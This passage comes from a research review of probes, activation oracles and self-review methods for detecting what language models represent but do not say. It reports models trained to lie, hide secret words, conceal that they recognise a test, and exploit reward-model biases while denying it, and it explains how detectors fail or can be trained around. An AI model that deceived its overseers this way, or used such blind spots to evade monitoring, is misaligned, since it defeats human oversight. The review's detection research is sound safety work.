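General facts kept their positions along the direction in both conversations, so the direction had not simply stopped working. The shift was similar when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation. It was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of the model and hardly present in the 4-billion-parameter version.

Stories changed the scores much less than the conversations did. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the Sun barely changed them, and a story about a language model that becomes conscious changed them somewhat more.

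The shifts were also easy to undo. In a scripted argument between two models about whether they are conscious, the scores swung back and forth as the speaker changed. When Lampinen and colleagues extended the chakra conversation with an exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies, the scores moved partway back.

Steering also became unreliable. The experiment used a separate direction, fitted to the hidden state just before the answer, where steering along it normally makes Gemma more likely to say "Yes". After the chakra conversation, it made "No" more likely, but after the consciousness conversation it worked as usual. Because this direction comes from a different token than the factuality direction, the experiment does not show whether Gemma uses the factuality direction when it answers.

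### Reading a reversed direction backwards

A strongly negative margin means that right and wrong answers are still far apart but have changed places. Anyone who knew this could recover the right answers by swapping the labels. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann, the philosophers who proposed the four conditions for belief, describe someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but they aren't the uncle's beliefs, because he buys shares based on what he believes himself.

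Swapping the labels might also fail on other questions about the same topic. Gemma got every chakra question wrong after the conversation, so the set had no question whose true answer also fit the conversation. If the direction now tracks whichever answer fits the conversation, the answers to a question about where the idea of chakras comes from would keep their original order, and swapping the labels would get it wrong. Testing both kinds of question would show whether the direction has reversed or now tracks what fits the conversation.

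### A new belief, a role or a faulty probe

The conversation may have changed what Gemma believes. A belief should respond to relevant information, and *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found that relevant text usually changes truth representations more than random text does. But *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) found that truth directions also respond to sentences that should make no difference. It would also be strange for a belief to reverse whenever the speaker changes.

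Lampinen and colleagues prefer a second interpretation, that the hidden states represent what is true for the role the model is playing. This fits the argument between two models, and it explains why a replayed script works as well as a real conversation, since both put the model in the role. It would also explain why stories have a weak effect, because they ask the model to write about a character rather than play one.

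The third reading is that the probe never measured truth. This is a claim about the probe, so it is compatible with either of the other readings. Levinstein and Herrmann give good reasons to take it seriously. Their probes for plain factual statements did worse than guessing on negated science facts. Adding the plain versions of those facts and some negated statements about companies to the training set raised accuracy only to 53–60%. Contrast-consistent search did no better than 57%, and in two of the three layers it had mostly learned to detect the negation.

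In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that this problem can depend on the layer. A probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" ranked negated statements almost perfectly backwards in layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, but correctly in the middle layers. This shows that a reversed score may come from sentence structure. It can't explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results, however, which came from the last nine layers of an older model.

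A probe's failure on a new kind of falsehood doesn't establish that the truth is missing, either. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained separate probes on facts, definitions, logic, fiction and ethics. Each worked well on the other four subjects but had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on answers a model had changed to agree with a user. A single probe trained on all the kinds of data did well on each of them, though it might still fail on a kind it had not seen. Steering along such general directions slightly worsened the model's answers, so the model may not use them.

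### Truth under a persona

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, came closest to separating the role's beliefs from the model's own. They define a model's default belief as what it consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. They then told three models to be a flat-earther, a medieval physician, a Party member from *1984* or one of twelve other characters, and collected false answers to questions that the models normally got right.

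Comparing an assistant's true answers with a character's false ones is too easy a test, because a probe can succeed by detecting the character's prompt. In a harder test, both answers came after the same character's prompt. In another, the true answer broke an instruction and the false one obeyed it. The model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets, and the probe compared "(13)" with "[11]". The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

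| Probe trained on | Separate prompts | Same character's prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain facts in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Plain facts, plus orders to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

In the obedience test, the probe trained only on plain facts ranked the false answer higher about nine times in ten. The last row shows the probe that von Klinski and colleagues designed. Its perfect score in the last column is unsurprising because its training included true answers that disobeyed an instruction. Its 0.976 under the characters' prompts is more impressive because its training included no characters. At least in these short exchanges, the probe could still decode the model's default answer when the model had been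 told to play someone who would deny it.

The new probe also stayed above 0.900 in Gemma 3 27B, the model in which Lampinen and colleagues saw the factuality direction reverse. Both groups trained on questions with an instruction to answer falsely, so that precaution alone can't explain the different results. Lampinen and colleagues used long conversations instead of one-line prompts, took the hidden state at "Yes" or "No" instead of at the end of a full reply, and asked about different subjects. Running the new probe on their conversations would help show which of these differences matter.

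Other detectors have failed on models that researchers trained to lie. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested detectors on 13 such reasoning models, whose written reasoning showed that they believed the opposite of what they said. Every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these than on models prompted to lie. A judge that read the reasoning still reached 82% balanced accuracy, partly because Cooney had selected models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs.

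### Whether the model relies on the role's claims

If a conversation has changed a model's belief, the model should also rely on the new claim elsewhere. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested this by having Llama 3.3 70B role-play historical characters such as Darwin, who accepted some claims now known to be false. They measured how far a truth probe's score for those claims moved, on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one. They also challenged the model to defend such claims and asked it questions whose answers depended on them.

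Prompting the model to play a character or training it on 300 answers written in character hardly changed the probe's readings. More intensive character training, based on a written account of the character's worldview, changed them more, as did training on bad medical advice. Training on such advice makes models behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment.

| | Shift towards true | Claims defended (%) | Consistent reasoning (%) |
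|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2 | 34.5 |
| Intensive character training | 0.12 | 62.3 | 70.1 |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56 | 82 |

The last row covers harmful falsehoods instead of historical ones, and its shift comes from claims that deny or excuse atrocities. Models also give up right answers when challenged, so the defence rates for false claims should be compared with those for true ones. The models trained on in-character answers had learned to speak as figures such as Darwin without relying much on those figures' mistakes. They defended 64.9% of the true claims that their characters would have accepted, compared with 14.2% of the false ones.

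Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, looked for signs of disbelief with a Jacobian lens, which translates a middle layer's hidden state into words by estimating its effect on the final layer's hidden state. When Qwen3-8B had a false fact in its prompt, words like "false" and "wrong" appeared far more than usual. The model was then trained on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document stating its fact at the start. After this training, it treated new false facts in its prompt much like true ones, and such words seldom appeared. When challenged, however, it gave up the facts more often than models trained on each fact separately.

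Researchers could distinguish between the readings by applying these methods to the conversations that reversed Gemma's scores. They would first need a probe that passes the obedience test, and questions on which the role's answer is sometimes true. After the chakra conversation, they could give Gemma an unrelated task that depends on the facts, such as checking an encyclopedia entry for errors. If Gemma was playing a role, the probe should still find the default answer, and Gemma should correct the entry. If its belief had changed, the probe should favour the new answer, and Gemma should leave the false claims in. The researchers would have to give the task without hinting that the role is over, because the exchange in which the model criticised itself was enough to move the scores.

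### Flawed arguments with right conclusions

A model's internal assessment can also shift while it reasons alone. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) asked models to grade 1,001 maths solutions that reached the right answer by flawed reasoning. The researchers had shuffled the steps, deleted one, removed a premise from the problem or replaced the argument with a circular one. Claude Fable 5, the best of nine leading models, caught 83.4% of the flawed solutions and GPT-5 caught 51.6%, although every model could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems.

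The researchers trained probes at ten points in the reasoning of the grader, GPT-OSS-20B, using sound solutions that it accepted and flawed ones that it rejected. They then applied the probes to flawed solutions that it accepted. The average probability the probes gave to "valid" rose from about 0.5 at the start to above 0.8 just before the verdict. The grader's verdict always matched the truth in the training examples, so the rise may show the grader settling on its verdict.

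Sun and colleagues write that the right answer overrides the representation of invalid reasoning. But on average, the model started out undecided. Similarly, Llama never formed a strong preference for the right answer when a user had suggested a wrong one.

The average combines very different results for different kinds of flaw. A probe trained on all the cases identified 84.0% of the solutions with shuffled steps as invalid, while the model rejected only 22.8%. The probe must therefore have flagged at least 79% of the shuffled solutions that the model accepted. For solutions with missing steps, the probe identified only 56.9% and the model rejected 41.1%. The hidden states therefore often contained a sign of the shuffling, though a probe could detect an unusual order of steps without the model having judged it to be a mistake.

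To test whether the right answer caused the errors, Sun and colleagues replaced the answer's hidden states with those of a number one higher. This reversed 52–86% of the mistaken verdicts in four open models, and the probe's estimate of validity now fell during the reasoning. The answer therefore influences the verdict, but a solution with a wrong answer deserves rejection whatever its steps. In one published example, the model rejected the solution because of the altered number, not the empty argument.

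### Reasoning as context

A chain of thought is also context, and it can be much longer than the conversations that reversed Gemma's scores. Nobody has to be arguing with the model, since *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) also counts changes that follow ordinary reading or research as belief shifts. If a model adopts a false premise early in its reasoning and builds on it for thousands of tokens, a probe trained on short factual statements might start scoring whatever follows from that premise as true. Lampinen and colleagues did not test this, and the drift in the graders is only indirect evidence for it. This effect could explain why Subhnil and colleagues' probe rated most of the ruined maths solutions as likely to be right.

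Someone who paused the model and tested the probe on a general fact, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, could miss the problem. The probe would probably classify that fact correctly even if the probe's readings had reversed on the subject the model was reasoning about, because general facts kept their positions in Gemma's internal representation.

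## Using internal signals when nobody can check the answer

Researchers can test a probe on whether sound travels through a vacuum because they know that it doesn't. Nearly every experiment on hidden correct answers uses known answers like this to train the detector, choose its threshold or score it. But people most need to elicit latent knowledge (ELK) when they can't check the answer. For example, a company might ask a model whether a million lines of code contain a security flaw that no human reviewer could find.

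People would have to train a detector on questions they can answer and rely on it for ones they can't. Mallen and colleagues' best probe, trained on easy questions, still worked on hard ones with a moderate loss in performance. The detector's threshold also has to carry over, and the threshold for Shapira and colleagues' probe didn't when users applied a new kind of pressure.

The signal also has to reflect whether an answer is true. A detector could instead pick up what people would say, as the human simulator does, or what fits the conversation, as Gemma's factuality direction may have done after the discussion of chakras.

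### How many alarms are real

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, and for 50 of them (5%) it represents the right answer but gives a wrong one. A detector catches 80% of these overrides, which makes 40 true alarms. It also wrongly flags 10% of the other 950 answers, which makes 95 false alarms. Only 40 of the 135 alarms are real:

$$\frac{0.80 \times 0.05}{0.80 \times 0.05 + 0.10 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.040}{0.135} \approx 0.30$$

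This is a good detector by the usual measure. If its scores for overrides and for other answers follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is about 0.93. AUROC compares one positive case with one negative case, so it stays the same however rare the positive cases are. The value of an alarm doesn't:

| Overrides per 1,000 answers | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
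| 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% |

Whether 30% is good enough depends on what happens after an answer is flagged. If an expert can check answers with some effort, the detector is very useful, because checking the 135 flagged answers instead of all 1,000 finds four fifths of the overrides. If nobody can check, the only options are to distrust the flagged answers or replace them. Replacing them could correct at most 40 wrong answers but spoil up to 95 right ones, and correcting any of them requires the detector to supply the right answer as well as the flag.

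Without an answer key, people also can't tell which row of the table applies. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 10% would produce 100 alarms if there were no overrides, so 135 alarms suggest that some are real. But if the false-alarm rate has risen to 13.5% on the new questions, all 135 could be false.

### Forecasts whose outcome nobody knows yet

Forecasting comes closer to ELK than most tests do, because nobody knows the truth when the model answers, but it becomes known later. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studies Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained further on forecasting. The model receives a question and some news articles, reasons about them, then gives a short answer and the probability that this answer is right. The researchers trained probes to predict from its hidden states whether the answer would turn out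 to be right, and did the same for two general models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air.

They were mainly interested in how well calibrated the forecasts were. To measure this, they sorted the $N$ forecasts into bins by stated probability and calculated the expected calibration error:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of forecasts in bin $b$, $\mathrm{acc}(b)$ is the share that came true, and $\mathrm{conf}(b)$ is their average stated probability. If a model gives half of its forecasts a probability of 90% and 70% of those come true, while the other half are perfectly calibrated, the error is 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10, or ten percentage points.

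Eternis-Forecaster was overconfident. When it stated a probability of about 93%, it was right 70% of the time, and at 75% it was right 44% of the time. The table compares its stated probabilities with the probe's estimates, with calibration error in percentage points:

| | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe | Error, stated | Error, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.76 | 0.76 | 9.3 | 4.4 |
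| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.67 | 0.77 | 28.7 | 5.4 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.69 | 0.78 | 25.5 | 10.2 |

For Eternis-Forecaster, the probe halved the calibration error but was no better than the model's own stated probabilities at telling right forecasts from wrong ones. This is a milder finding than the paper's title suggests. The stated probabilities were only on the wrong scale, much like the model that answered "YES" to every question, so rescaling them might have worked as well as a probe. In a separate test on maths problems with a model trained to be well calibrated, rescaled stated confidence had a slightly lower calibration error than the probe (12.5 points against 14.3).

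In the GLM models, the probes also ranked forecasts better, an improvement that rescaling can't produce. When Sarfati and colleagues removed responses whose reasoning had already given the answer, part of the gain for GLM-4.7-Flash disappeared and the rest was within the noise. For GLM-4.5-Air, a clear advantage of 0.11 in AUROC remained after a similar check.

A probe can predict whether a model's forecast will be right without detecting any hidden knowledge of the future. Eternis-Forecaster was right 86–94% of the time when the articles in its prompt mentioned the eventual answer and 26–33% of the time otherwise. Probes at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, predicted success with an AUROC of about 0.76, but they may largely have detected whether the articles were helpful.

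The probe was also less well calibrated on questions from the news site Al Jazeera, where its error rose from 4.4 to 14.0 points, so anyone relying on the original figure would have trusted the probe far too much. Its error was still slightly lower than the 17.8 points for stated probabilities.

### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

Sarfati and colleagues also used the probes to look for unfaithful reasoning. They removed one article at a time and compared the new forecast with the original. In 460 cases the stated probability moved by more than five percentage points, and in 107 of these (23%) the reasoning text changed no more than it would between two ordinary attempts. The text comparison counted shared words and matching strings of characters, so it could miss a small edit that reverses an argument.

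Across these cases and others in which the researchers added a fake article, the probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the forecast 83.6% of the time. It still did so in 78.5% of the 107 silent cases. (The model was more open about the fake articles. It adopted the false evidence and cited it on 81.2% of questions, and adopted it silently on 2.5%.)

So the hidden states reflect an influence that the text leaves out. But using them to detect lies requires running the model with and without the article, and anyone who does that can see the stated probability change without a probe. A method that detected the influence from one run would be much more useful.

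A larger version of the forecaster, with 32 billion parameters, may often have no right answer to elicit. On 67% of questions, the answer it gave when researchers made it respond without reasoning matched the one it usually gave after reasoning. When the forced answer was wrong, the right one was usually not among the model's probable candidates. Sarfati and colleagues call these errors "genuine ignorance". A detector of wrong forecasts would be correct to flag them, but reading the hidden states could not correct a forecast if the model had never represented the right answer.

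### Activation oracles

A probe gives a number for one property that researchers chose in advance. An activation oracle, the kind of tool that Anthropic used on the triangle problem, can answer many different questions about hidden states in ordinary words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs by adding a small set of trainable weights to a copy of the model they wanted to study. The question to the oracle begins with placeholder tokens, one for each hidden state. After the oracle's second layer, the software adds the studied model's hidden state $v_i$ to the placeholder's own state $h_i$, scaled to the same length:

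$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

The oracle then has to answer using whatever it can extract from $h_i'$. It learned from about a million examples of three kinds:

- Questions about the instructions given to a model, such as what tone they asked it to use.
- Yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive.
- Predicting up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the hidden states.

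The researchers know the answers to all of these, so the training resembles that of the ELK reporter, and it works on other questions only if it generalizes.

Karvonen and colleagues tested this on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. One group of models gave hints about a secret word without writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading the models' internals. In another test, models had learned facts about 100 invented people, and the oracle had to recover one, such as a favourite food, from the hidden states for the person's name. It was right about 14% of the time for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The facts weren't in the prompt, so the oracle did more than repeat nearby text. But most of its answers were wrong, and it often guessed without expressing uncertainty.

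### Estimating whether a model suspects a test

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used an oracle to estimate how often the model suspected it was being tested without mentioning it. This poses the same problem as looking for an answer to a user's question, because the model may represent something it doesn't report and nobody has the true label.

Anthropic tested the model in a contrived scenario that gives it an opportunity for blackmail. The researchers took 50 random tokens from each response and had the oracle describe the hidden state at each one. They counted a response as showing awareness of a test if Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged that at least one description mentioned it. By this measure, unstated awareness was very common. When the researchers steered the model away from a "testing" direction, it almost stopped mentioning tests in its text. The rate of awareness based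 on the oracle's descriptions also fell a lot, but stayed fairly high.

A response counts as aware if the oracle mentions a test at any of 50 tokens, so even a small error rate per token can produce many false positives. If the oracle wrongly mentioned a test for 2% of tokens, independently of one another, $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or 64%, of responses would count as aware even if none were. The drop under steering shows that the oracle's descriptions weren't all random. But steering removes the "testing" direction from the hidden states, so a drop would occur even if the model had never suspected a test in any useful sense. Applying the same rule to ordinary conversations would show how often responses count as aware when there is no test.

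Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, created a case with labels. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its reply when it recognised a test, and to leave both the symbol and any talk of tests out of its reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from earlier hidden states, using ten probes, 22 versions of the Jacobian lens and an activation oracle. The table gives the AUROC of the best of each kind on four sets of prompts:

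| | Real user chats | Reasoning problems | EvalAwareBench | Triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Activation oracle | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.52 |

None of the tools was reliable. Even these figures overstate their performance, because the researchers picked the best readings using the same data. The last two sets contain prompts for studying test awareness. On the reasoning problems, the first word of the prompt alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.97. When the researchers turned off the oracle's added weights, the best version of the untrained model reached a median of 0.58 over the four sets, compared with 0.63 for the oracle.

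The symbol is an imperfect label because it followed cues typical of exam questions but not signs that a request had been designed to test the model's safety. Still, telling the model that it was not being evaluated cut the symbol's rate below 1%, so the idea of a test did affect it. A detector that fails on such obvious cases can't be trusted to measure subtler ones.

### Telling a reading from an invention

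An oracle's answer can be true even if it uses nothing in the hidden state beyond the nearby text. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* describes "text inversion", in which an oracle reconstructs that text from the hidden state and answers as any reader of it would. It also reports that oracles' answers were often vague and became confidently wrong when the researchers pressed for details.

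An obvious control is to give the text to another model. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to identify the native language of an essay's author, the age of a blogger and the period of a book. It was usually more accurate when it read descriptions of its own hidden states than when it read the text, so the descriptions revealed information it couldn't readily report. However, Claude Opus 4.8, reading only the text, did much better than Qwen3-8B did with either source. Someone who already has a stronger model to read the text would therefore gain little from these descriptions.

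The same control gives discouraging results for explanations of behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether several tools helped predict how a model's behaviour would change after an edit to its prompt, and found that none improved on reading the transcript.

Asking an oracle the same question several times helps catch answers it makes up at random. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, took ten answers for each secret-word test and kept only the cases in which at least eight agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the cases remained, so the filter removed roughly three fifths of the right answers as well as nearly all the wrong ones. They also found that some oracles tended to answer "No". On a sycophancy task, one such oracle was right only 50% of the time, but the difference between its scores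 for "Yes" and "No" gave an AUROC of 0.83.

Agreement can't expose an error that a tool makes every time. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested an "introspection adapter", a set of added weights meant to make any fine-tuned model describe what it learned. When it couldn't detect a behaviour, it consistently described a wrong one, with a hallucination rate above 95%. Their own adapter detected all seven behaviours they tried and roughly halved the hallucination rate. But they trained it separately for each model on that model's fine-tuning data, so an auditor would need that data to use it.

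An activation oracle's failure to report a concept is also unreliable evidence that the concept is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether a hidden state contains a concept from whether the oracle can put it into words, and describes oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

### Descriptions that need no answer key

The descriptions that Bazzani and Mossing used came from a newer tool that avoids labels altogether. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe a hidden state in words and another to rebuild the hidden state from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for a close match:

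$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert h - R(z)\big\rVert^2, \qquad z \sim V(\cdot \mid h)$$

where $V$ writes the description $z$ of the hidden state $h$, and $R$ turns it back into numbers. Nobody has to know what $h$ means, which makes the method attractive for ELK. But nothing in $L$ requires $z$ to be true. A false sentence earns the same reward as a true one if it helps $R$ equally.

The descriptions contain some made-up claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that they usually get the theme right but the details wrong, for example by naming a particular king when the text mentions only the dynasty. This is a problem for ELK because the right answer is often a detail, such as 24 instead of 48. Claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

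Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that with more training, descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour but also included more unsupported details. Chen proposes rewarding a description for the whole range of hidden states that would fit it, which kept descriptions useful and slowed the increase in unsupported details. Bazzani and Mossing rewarded claims that another model could confirm from the text. When they used this reward throughout training, descriptions became vague, but a short period of it at the end made them more accurate. Such a reward can only teach accuracy about things a judge can check, so the reporter's old problem remains.

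There are two ways to test a description without the true label. One is to change the input and see whether the description changes as it should. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found more signs that the model suspected it was being tested in descriptions from test transcripts than in those from real use, and fewer after they made the tests more realistic. The other way is to steer the model with an edited description and see whether its output changes to match. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a rhyme, the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made related changes, converted both versions back to hidden states, and steered the model along the difference. About half the time, the model's line then ended in "mouse" or "house". This is good evidence that the description captured a plan the model used, though it tests the plan as a whole and not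 each detail in the text.

### Split Personality Training

Developers can also train the model to review itself instead of building an outside reader. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) added weights that stay off while the model answers a user. The software then turns them on and prompts the model for an honest review of the answer, ending in PASS or FAIL. The main model never receives the review, so developers can make the reviewer as suspicious as they like without hurting the main model's performance.

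The reviewer needs examples of honest reviews. If an outsider could have written those reviews from the answer alone, the model might learn to imitate that outsider and so become a human simulator. So Dietz and colleagues had the model answer each request under a neutral instruction and under one that encouraged misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reviews after seeing both instructions and both answers. The training labels therefore contain some information that isn't in the answer, but they still depend on what Claude could work out.

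The main test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had learned to exploit invented biases in a reward model (the system that scores answers during training) and to deny doing so. For instance, it mentioned countries' populations because the reward model supposedly gave higher scores to answers that included them.

| Reviewer | Exploiting answers flagged (%) | Clean answers passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
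| The same model without the added weights | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1 | 98.3 |
| Split Personality Training, best version | 96.6 | 95.3 |

Half of the answers in this test were exploiting ones. If only 5% were, as in the example with 1,000 answers, the best version would produce 48 true alarms and 45 false ones. That is far better than 40 true and 95 false, but nearly half the alarms would still be false.

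Some reviews named the exact bias, as in "my reward model favors responses that mention country populations parenthetically". Ordinary Llama lacks this information, so the reviews weren't merely plausible guesses. But the model had learned about the biases in training, and the reviewer shares its weights, so the reviewer could recognise a bias from the written answer without using the hidden states that produced it. Other results in the paper fit this explanation. The reviewer could often list biases when given an empty conversation, and overall accuracy fell from 96% to 85–87% when the researchers kept the answer's original hidden states instead of letting the added weights process the conversation again. Testing the reviewer on similar answers by another model would help to settle whether it uses the hidden states. If it flagged those answers equally often, and its reviews described remembering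 why it had written them, it would be recognising the text and fabricating the memory.

On Qwen3-14B, the reviewer also did better than a linear probe on kinds of misbehaviour absent from its training (90.6% against 81.0%). The exception was fabricated statistics, which it detected very poorly unless its training had included examples. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may invent a number without representing it as false, in which case an honest reviewer has nothing to confess. This seriously limits the reviewer's use for factual questions, because confessing to a motive is a different ability from knowing the right answer.

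### Keeping the detector out of training

Training a model until it no longer sets off a detector can make even a good detector less informative. The alarms might stop because the model now reports what it represents, or because training has changed the representation so that the detector misses it. The detector's readings would look the same in both cases. Repeatedly choosing the version of a model with the fewest alarms carries the same risk to a lesser degree.

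Probes and oracles are therefore safer to use for audits than as a source of reward. Developers can respond to an alarm by looking for a cause, such as the wrong stored answer in the triangle problem, and correcting it. They would also need to keep some detectors and test questions out of this process, and retest every detector after further training, since the hidden states it was fitted to may have changed.

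Anthropic follows a similar policy for written reasoning. When training Claude Opus 4.6 with reinforcement learning, it tried to keep the content of the model's reasoning from directly affecting the reward, but a technical error let the reasoning do so in fewer than 0.01% of episodes.
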